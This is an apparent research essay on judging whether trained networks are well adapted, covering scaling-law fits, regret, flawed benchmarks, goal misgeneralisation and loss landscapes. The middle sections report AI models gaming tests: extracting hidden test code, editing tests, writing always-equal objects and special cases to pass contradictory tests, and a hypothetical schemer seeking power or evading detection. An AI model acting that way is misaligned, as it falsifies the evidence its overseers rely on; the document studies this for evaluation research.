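*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

Take a network with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which is 20 tokens per weight. As a baseline, take a network a thousand times smaller with a thousand times less text:

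- large network: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974
- small network: 1.8172 + 0.9006 + 0.9409 = 3.659

The reducible loss is 1.842 for the small baseline network and 0.157 for the large one, a reduction of 1 − 0.157/1.842 = 91.5%. Without *E*, we could only say that the total loss fell by 46%, which would make it look as if about half of the possible improvement remained.

The 91.5% depends on both the baseline and the fit. If we compare the large network with uniform guessing among 32,000 tokens, which has a loss of 10.37, the share removed is 98.2%. The original fit had *E* = 1.6934, and Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference partly to an optimiser that stopped too early. With the original constants, the large network removes 88% of the small one's reducible loss. This is close to 91.5%, but the reducible loss that remains is 0.227 instead of 0.157, or 45% more. Estimates of the remaining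 loss are much less stable than estimates of the share removed, and we need the remaining loss to say that a network is near the best possible.

Any single fit is also open to doubt. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, the fits' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this difference arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75. The worked example is itself an extrapolation, since the networks in the original experiments had at most about 16 billion weights.

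Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, found a related problem with experiments that all use the same number of tokens per weight. The two shrinking terms then rise and fall together, so the data can't separate *A* from *B*, although they can still determine their combined effect. This matters less for the 91.5%, because both networks have 20 tokens per weight and the calculation uses only the sum of the two terms. It would be a serious problem for judging whether the large network needs more weights or more text.

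Dropping the floor, *E*, from the fit does not solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia language models with and without *E*, and the two exponents differed by nearly a factor of two.

The floor also depends on the data. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fitted the same formula to networks that model individual biological cells and got *E* ≈ 2.90 nats. A loss of 3.0 nats would leave only about 0.10 nats of reducible loss on the cell data, but 1.18 nats on the text data above.

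### Regret

Rewards need the same two reference points. A *policy* π is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and *V*(π) is the average total reward that the policy earns. Its *regret* is its distance from the best policy:

regret(π) = max *V*(π′) − *V*(π), where π′ ranges over the allowed policies

In the invented mazes, the best policy steps on the green tile every time. Agent A did so in 70 of the 100 new mazes, so its estimated regret is 0.30 per maze. The untrained agent F did so in 7, so its estimated regret is 0.93. A has closed 68% of the gap between F and the best policy.

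The allowed policies are a reference class, and regret depends on which ones are included. A small network may be unable to carry out the best policy, in which case its regret would be smaller if measured only against policies it could carry out. For most realistic tasks nobody knows the best policy's reward, so researchers substitute the reward of the best known agent or a skilled person. This "regret" can be negative, because the network may outperform the substitute.

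There is one important case where theory supplies the ceiling exactly. Developers who train a language model on rewards often penalise it for drifting away from its base model. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* with reward *r*(*x*, *y*), they maximise the average over prompts of

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base model, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

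π*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) = Σ π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β), summed over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting for *r* in the definition of *J* gives, for any policy and any one prompt,

*J*(π) = β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence is never negative, so the highest achievable value is β log *Z*(*x*), and any policy's regret is β times its divergence from the optimal policy.

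Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and β = 0.5. Then *Z* = 0.2*e*² + 0.8 = 2.28. The optimal policy is correct 0.2*e*²/2.28 = 65% of the time, and the ceiling on *J* is 0.41. A network that is correct 90% of the time, and otherwise resembles the base model, earns more reward, but a penalty of 0.57 reduces its *J* to 0.33. It is therefore worse than the optimal policy by the objective the developers chose, although most people who want correct answers would prefer it.

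Finding the ceiling is harder for real models, because no one can sum over all possible responses. *Z* is also the average of exp(*r*/β) over the base model's own responses, so developers can estimate it by sampling. This works badly when β is small. With β = 0.05, a response with reward 1 that the base model gives once in a million times contributes about 485 to *Z*, while all the responses with reward 0 together contribute at most 1. A sample of a thousand responses would almost certainly miss the response with reward 1.

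### When the test is at fault

A held-out score avoids the problem of memorised training examples only if the examples are held out and the scoring is correct. SWE-bench Verified, which was released in August 2024 and became a standard test of programming ability, turned out to have problems with both.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes all of a set of tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

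The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details the description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour the description had left out.

These flaws lower the ceiling. 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole test. If no model could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so what looked like 19 points of room for improvement may have been fewer than 3. (The audit can't give a rate for the whole test, because OpenAI picked out the problems that o3 found hard. For the same reason it would tend to miss problems that are too easy to pass.)

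The other problem was *contamination*, the presence of test material in the training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for some problems. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so its questions might have revealed them, and OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. There was also evidence that didn't depend on the questioning, since GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

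OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public problems are broken. Automated screening marked 286 as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher examined these more closely and confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public problems). In a separate review, engineers, five to a problem, confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the full set that found 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable.

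The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With so many broken problems in the test, the rate could be so high only if models were passing some of the broken ones. One reason they could is that some tests accept incomplete fixes. The agent review listed this as the main flaw in about 30 of the 200 problems it found broken. The other 170 had flaws that should mostly hinder a correct solver. Excluding them leaves 561 problems, or 76.7% of the test. A score of 80.3% is about 587 problems, so the best model must have passed at least 26 of the 170. It may have guessed what the tests required or already known it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

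If a test rejects every network's correct answer, all the scores fall together but the ranking stays the same, so a claim of adaptedness based on *q* is unaffected. Contamination can change the ranking because it helps only the networks that saw the answers. A network might rank first out of fifty because its developers collected their training text a few months later than everyone else and picked up the answers.

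### Picking the best of twenty

A sound test can also mislead if the developers use it to choose the network. Suppose they train 20 networks with different settings, and all 20 are equally good, with an expected score of 70. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developers keep the network with the highest score and report that score.

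The highest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 points, so the reported score will typically be about 71.9. On a fresh test, the same network will average 70. The score drops because the developers chose the network partly for its luck on the first test, not because the network got worse or anyone cheated. With 5 candidates the expected excess is 1.2 points, and with 100 it is 2.5.

If the candidates differ in true ability, picking the top scorer is still sensible, but its score will tend to overstate its ability. If true abilities also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's measured score will be about 2.6 points above the average candidate's, and on average half of that lead will be real.

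Many tests have too few problems to bring the standard error down to 1 point. For a network that passes 80% of the time, that takes 1,600 independent problems. With 500 problems, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the best of 20 equally good candidates would look about 3.3 points better than it is if their errors were independent. The excess would usually be somewhat smaller because the candidates all face the same problems, and an unusually easy set raises every score without helping any one candidate win.

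Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the network with one set of data and reporting its score on another. A score they used to choose the network is not a held-out score, even if the network was never trained on the data. This separation is harder to guarantee with public tests, because developers tend to adopt training recipes that do well on famous tests, and each new model then reflects many earlier selections.

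### Four conditions

For a score to support the claim that a network is well adapted, four things have to be true:

1. **The network could have scored badly.** A control can check this. Train the same architecture on shuffled labels, and see whether the score drops. Training accuracy on CIFAR10 doesn't drop, and test accuracy falls to chance.
2. **The score did not choose the network.** A reader needs to know how many candidates the developers scored on this data, including the ones that they threw away.
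3. **The floor and the ceiling are known, at least roughly.** An untrained network or a guesser can usually supply the floor. The ceiling takes more work, e.g. an audit of the test or a fitted *E* with an honest margin of error.
4. **The score bears on the use in question.** No amount of care with the other three conditions can make up for measuring the wrong thing.

In the maze example, Agent A's held-out reward meets the first three, assuming nobody used the new mazes to choose A. It is good evidence for someone who wants an agent that walks to green tiles, but not for the designers, who wanted one that gets out of the maze.

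## What if the reward and the intended task come apart?

Researchers have built real counterparts of the invented maze agents. In the best-known case, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so memorising a few sequences of moves doesn't help. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach the coin reliably.

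The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained from different seeds did the same.

### What the agent was running towards

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right, since the coin had always been beside a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

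The training method also used a *critic*, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and seeing a coin made no detectable difference. Training on a single reward had therefore taught the critic and the part that chooses actions different substitutes for the coin.

A low score in the new levels could also mean that the agent had simply stopped working. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term *goal misgeneralisation* for an agent that earns little reward in a new environment but still acts competently towards something else. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of positions and moves the agent goes through:

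*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) *η*(*R*), summed over reward functions *R*

*p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) *η*(*d*), summed over fixed rules of behaviour *d*

The first is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second is its probability if the agent is following a rule without pursuing anything. The weights *η* express how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. An agent misgeneralises if it receives low reward and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

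In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a −log *p* of 14.1 on the first explanation and 30 on the second, which makes the first about 8 million times more likely. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere scored 72 and 69, giving it only a 7% chance of being goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments.

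An easier check is to also score the agent on the goal it is suspected of having learned instead. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures this by counting the keys an agent carries. The levels that distinguish collecting keys from opening chests have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

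### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.50% of the time, so most of the trained agent's apparent success could have come from running into coins by accident.

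The difference of 3.6 points is too large to be due to chance with that many levels. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent was just better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They also watched it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it. Without the crude program as a baseline, we might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin more than half the time.

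Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which independently replicates the experiment, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the task, though. When the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

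Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy. Their algorithm used unrewarded footage from the new levels to produce two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person picked the right one, and after further training the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. Some of them work at the company that owns the algorithm, and they tested it only on this game, so it is unclear how well the result generalizes.

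### A good reward in the wrong levels

CoinRun's reward was for collecting coins, which is what the designers wanted the agent to do. When the environment changed in the new levels, the agent did badly on both the reward and the intended task. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from *reward misspecification*, in which the agent does something unintended that scores highly on the reward the designers wrote. Reward hacking is a form of reward misspecification.

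"Misgeneralised" describes a network's relation to its reward, and whether that is a fault depends on whether the reward was good. In the invented maze example, the designers rewarded green tiles. Agent D earned that reward in 93 training mazes but in only 31 of the new ones, because it was going to exits instead. It fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation better than any of the other agents, yet it is the one the designers would want to keep. Agent A generalised the reward much more faithfully but reached only 3 exits.

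*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can write an imperfect reward and then get a network that generalises badly even from that reward.

### Eleven hours, or more than two hundred and seventy

When a network hacks its reward, its measured performance depends on how the scorers treat the hacks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

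METR wanted to measure the model's *50% time horizon*. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person would need, and the horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon isn't how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might spend only twenty minutes on a task that takes a person ten hours, and it would succeed about half the time.

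METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. Its estimate of the horizon depended on how it scored those attempts:

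| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. The middle one has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to it, because METR discarded the cheating attempts. That estimate's interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

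The lowest figure has the narrowest interval, but it depends on METR having found the cheating and classified it correctly. Any missed cheating would push the estimate up. The standard rule also counts a shortcut as a failure, even if the model could have done the task honestly. So 11.3 hours is a fair estimate of how well the model does within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model can do.

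The scoring rule also affects comparisons between models. At 11.3 hours, Transformer puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Ranking it ahead of both at 270 hours would be unfair, because METR's standard figures for other models count cheating as failure, and a fair ranking has to score every model by the same rule.

METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so this judgement is less independent than a time horizon would have been. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

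### Tests that no honest program can pass

METR had to detect the cheating before it could decide how to count it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the detection problem by using programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

Zhong and colleagues started from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task descriptions. Each task has two versions. In the *one-off* version, one test requires a wrong answer. For example, if the description implies that *f*(2) is 4, the test might require 5. In the *conflicting* version, the correct test stays and a second test requires a different answer for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the original, correct repair and an empty one against the altered tests, and removed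 any task where either passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks, in addition to 103 from LiveCodeBench.

The model's instructions in the main experiments were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. The ideal score is 0%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

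Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. One solution counted how many times a function had run so that it could return something different the second time. Another defined an object that counts as equal to any piece of text, which satisfies two contradictory tests.

An ordinary benchmark can't separate cheating from honest work because it records only the sum of two things:

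P(pass) = P(pass and follow the description) + P(pass and violate it)

Two models might both score 80%, even though one passes honestly every time and the other violates the description in 30% of all tasks. Impossible tasks are designed so that no model can pass them honestly, so the pass rate on them is the rate of successful violations.

A model with a low cheating rate may still have tried to cheat and failed. It may also be incompetent, since a program that does nothing gets 0%, as would an untrained network. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the same model's score on the unaltered tasks, which Zhong and colleagues also report. We also can't infer much from it about how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists, because the model might look for a trick only after honest attempts have failed.

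The cheating rates also vary with the conditions. Across four wordings of the instructions, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks ranged from 92% down to 1%, although the wording made no significant difference on the original tasks. The loosest instructions were to pass all the tests, so "cheating" is a slightly unfair word for doing so. The strictest were to stop if the model found a faulty test, and OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% of the time. When models could abandon a task and flag it for a person, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at the original tasks.

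So it makes little sense to quote "the cheating rate of GPT-5" without stating what instructions and access the model had. Both are part of the environment to which the model is said to be adapted.

There is good evidence that training can cause this behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning in coding environments that could be hacked for reward. Its hacking rate on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. They had first trained other copies of the model to follow a written constitution that prohibited gaming evaluations, but those copies also learned to hack the coding tasks. The copies kept some of their earlier training, since they still hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike the coding environments.

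### What does high reward imply about aims?

The behavioral selection model, the account of AI motives from the opening section, gives a reason to doubt that a high cheating rate shows a network is after reward. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a rating from another network, and some of the tests are faulty. The reward-seeker, the schemer (which wants reward only so that it gets deployed) and the patchwork of habits would all get the highest reward available. The habits in the patchwork might be writing special cases for faulty tests and flattering whoever reads the answer.

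All three have the same *q* on training reward, and measuring the reward more accurately won't distinguish them. An agent with the motive the designers intended, to pass only the correct tests, scores lower than all three because it gives up the points for the faulty tests.

The differences show up later. The reward-seeker would probably keep pursuing whatever resembles a score. The schemer would try to gain power when it had a good opportunity, since power is useful for nearly any long-term goal. How the patchwork agent behaves would depend on its habits, and might not change much.

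To tell these agents apart, we need a situation in which they would act differently, as the passable wall was for "go right" and "go to the wall". Sometimes a model's written reasoning offers a clue. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. By the end, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers about as often as the original model did. But the reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers argued that their rules didn't cover the case, compared with 34% for the original model. Equal rates of bad behaviour had come with quite different reasoning. (Whether the written argument actually produced the answer is another question.)

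METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model showed much less cheating, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Better behavior would also reduce the cheating METR sees, so a clean record alone can't show which explanation is right.

The reward doesn't break these ties, but other features of training may do so predictably. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in small mazes. Each agent trained on either one goal object or two in succession. They then put every agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs.

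The reward didn't determine these choices, yet they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to some of the pairs, and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.73% of the time. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second even when the new goal didn't share the feature. The behavioral selection model needs priors of this sort, but these were measured in a toy setting and may not transfer even to similar settings. For example, when Langosco and colleagues made a maze agent choose between the colour and the shape of its old goal, it usually went by colour.

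The most important acknowledged limitation of the behavioral selection model is that it leaves out reflection. A capable system might think about what it wants and change its mind, and this could turn out to be the main source of AI motives. Systems that share memories or messages could also pass motives to one another after training, much as people get many of theirs from their culture. The model's predictions also assume that the system understands its circumstances. If an agent with a long-term plan mistakes a test for a real opportunity, it may give itself away, and training may then remove the plan.

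"Motivation" in this account is also only a summary of behaviour, not a claim about what happens inside the network. The author notes that the definition fits any behaviour, since we can always describe a system as wanting to do exactly what it did. This makes it easy to include habits and goals in one framework, but it means that we have to specify a motive in advance, as we do a fitness metric.

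### Is the intended task too vague to be a metric?

One objection is that the intended task may not provide a second metric that could differ from the reward. A reward is a number that a program can compute, but what the designers wanted is usually a loose set of wishes, and two designers on the same project may disagree about it.

The objection is right about some cases. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward doesn't determine which. Langosco and colleagues call it misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

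But designers who can't write down everything they want can often name something that any acceptable result must include. If *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are checks of this kind, then

P(acceptable) ≤ the smallest of P(*C*₁), P(*C*₂), …

A partial check can rule out a network without a full definition of the task, but it can't show that the network is acceptable. Agent A escaped 3 of the 100 new mazes. The designers may also care about speed or damage to the walls, and may never agree on how much, but A can't have done what they wanted in more than 3 of those mazes. The same reasoning gives Agent D an upper limit of 81, but D could still be unacceptable if it is very bad at everything else they care about.

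*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and a set of tests that check each feature separately. A hidden set of tests checks the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group results in another, while a hidden test does both in the same query. The specification requires the combinations to work, and every task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

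The hidden tests distinguish between the models very well, even though nobody has fully defined "a working database" here. All the models got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely. The coding agent Claude Code got almost the same visible score under three different search procedures, and its hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower. In an extreme case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

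Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the *reward hacking gap*, but reward hacking isn't its only possible cause. Making features work together is harder than making each one work, so an agent that tries honestly can still fail the hidden tests. In their results, weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if much of the gap came from inability. In *ImpossibleBench*, where models can pass only by cheating, the more capable models generally cheated more. Someone choosing between two agents may not need to know the cause, however, because either way the database fails on combined queries and the visible tests don't reveal it.

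A partial check can be faulty and reject good work, as many of the SWE-bench tests did. If developers start training on a check, it becomes part of the reward and they need a new one. The objection also still partly holds when the checks disagree. If one agent writes faster databases and another writes databases that lose less data, the designers have to decide how much data loss they would accept for more speed before they can call either agent better adapted.

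## Is the network better than the weight settings around it?

After choosing a metric, we still have to choose the alternatives. A common choice is the weight settings "near" the trained ones, or those "within reach" of gradient descent. These phrases can mean at least four different sets:

1. **The small ball** contains every weight setting within a small distance of the trained one. Researchers usually sample it by adding random noise to all the weights.
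2. **The low-loss region** contains every weight setting that a continuous path joins to the trained one, if the loss stays below a stated level all along the path.
3. **The same-start set** contains everything the same optimiser could have produced from the same starting weights within the same budget, e.g. with the examples in a different order.
4. **The further-training set** contains everything that more training could produce from the present weights, within a stated budget and with whatever data or reward the developers choose.

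In the invented maze example, the earlier checkpoint B belongs to agent A's same-start set but could lie well outside A's small ball. Agent D started from different random weights, so it isn't in the same-start set. But training A further in mazes where the exit isn't green might produce an agent that behaves like D. A could therefore be the best exit-finder in its small ball but a poor one compared with its further-training set.

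### Different weights, same function

A simple example is a network with one hidden unit that multiplies its input *x* by a weight *u* and then by a weight *v*, so its output is *uvx*. We train it on a single example, with input 1 and target 1, using the loss (*uv* − 1)².

Every setting on the curve *uv* = 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The low-loss region around (1, 1) therefore contains infinitely many zero-loss settings, all of which compute the same function. The setting (−1, −1) also computes that function, but no low-loss path joins it to (1, 1), because *u* would have to pass through zero, where the loss is 1.

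Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so each network has many copies that compute the same function. Larger networks have many more of these copies, and a single layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2,567 orderings. To find out how many alternatives a network beats, we therefore have to count functions rather than weight settings. One way is to treat two networks as the same when they give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs. If every function had equally many copies, the copies wouldn't change the fraction of alternatives beaten, but a layer with two identical units has only half as many distinct orderings as a layer with none.

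Most of the reordered copies are far away, so they matter little in a small ball. The size of the ball is a bigger problem, because the same small change to the weights can change what the network does by a little or a lot. Adding 0.1 to *v* changes the function from *x* to 1.1*x* at (1, 1), but from *x* to 2*x* at (10, 0.1).

### Does training stop at a local optimum?

A weight setting is a local optimum of the loss if no small change improves it. The usual test checks that the gradient is zero, so the loss has no slope in any direction, and that the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. The eigenvalues of the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, give the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. When the gradient is zero, a negative eigenvalue means that some small change lowers the loss. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the setting is a local optimum.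 If some are zero and the rest positive, the test is inconclusive.

Checking whether a network is a local optimum isn't useful when the metric is accuracy. If a network always gives the same answer to the same question, a small enough change to its weights will leave all its answers the same, unless two answers were exactly tied. So on a fixed set of questions, nearly every weight setting, including a random one, is a local optimum of accuracy, meaning that no sufficiently small change improves it. To make a claim that could be false, we have to state how large the changes are.

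The test makes sense for the training loss, but trained networks often fail it. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, followed networks through training and found that when the loss seemed to have converged, the weights had not reached a point of zero gradient and were still moving a long way through flat regions.

One reason is the size of the steps. Suppose the loss along some direction is λ*z*²/2, where *z* is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature. Gradient descent with step size η replaces *z* with (1 − ηλ)*z* at each step, which shrinks *z* only if λ is below 2/η. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In the tiny network, the largest curvature at a zero-loss setting is 2(*u*² + *v*²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), although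 both settings compute the same function.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on the full data at every step and found that the largest curvature typically ends up hovering just above this limit of 2/η. The loss fluctuates over short periods but keeps falling over long ones.

*Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) points out that there may be no weight setting where training can settle. Developers often use *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Some groups of weights can shrink together without affecting the outputs, because a later step rescales the signal. Shrinking such a group always lowers the penalty, so the gradient can't be zero unless those weights are all zero.

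Other evidence agrees, though not for every network. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that the weights often oscillate indefinitely. In experiments reported in *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), the size of the gradient fell with good optimisers on CIFAR10 and on the language model BERT. It hardly fell on GPT-2 and rose on ImageNet, while the loss kept improving on both. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) extends the analysis to language model pretraining, where it reports that the edge of stability is widespread, along with an "edge of convexity" that involves downward curvature. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines the same subject for Muon, a newer optimiser.

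Training of language models also stops when the budget runs out. Under the refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling the training text for a network with 70 billion weights from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion tokens would lower its loss by about 0.017 nats. The law describes separate training runs, so it shows that the same architecture has better weight settings, but not that they are close to the network's current ones.

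The claim that training found a local optimum is therefore usually false, or at least unproven, if taken literally. It could still be true that few nearby settings are better, or that none is much better.

### Random guesses around Qwen2.5

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested a claim of this kind. They define the *solution density* around a network as

δ(*m*) = P[ *s*(*w* + ε) ≥ *s*(*w*) + *m* ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²*I*)

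Here *w* is the trained weight setting, *s* is the score on some task and *m* is a margin. The noise ε adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each weight. If the reference class consists of these noisy copies, δ(0) is the *q* of the five-part claim, so a low δ(0) means the network beats nearly all of these copies.

Gan and Isola made 1,000 copies each of several Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and added noise with σ = 0.005 to the weights of each copy. They scored the copies on three sets of math problems. The small models sat on local peaks of accuracy, while the large ones sat in what Gan and Isola call a "valley", with many better settings around them. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the share of 500 copies that at least matched the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, which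 requires combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

However, a network can be better than the weight settings around it and still perform very badly. The smallest model in Gan and Isola's main results solves only 0.1% of the Countdown problems, so nearby settings could hardly do much worse.

A share of about half is also less surprising than it sounds. Suppose the score changes smoothly with the weights. Let *g* be its gradient at *w*, and let *c* be its total curvature, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is negative if the score mostly curves downwards. When many directions contribute to the curvature, the noise changes the score by about *g*·ε + σ²*c*/2, and

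δ(0) ≈ Φ( σ*c* / 2‖*g*‖ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As σ shrinks, this approaches Φ(0) = 1/2 for any network whose gradient isn't exactly zero. The reason is simple. If a tiny change makes the score worse, the opposite change makes it better. (Copies that merely tie with the original also count, which can push the share above half.)

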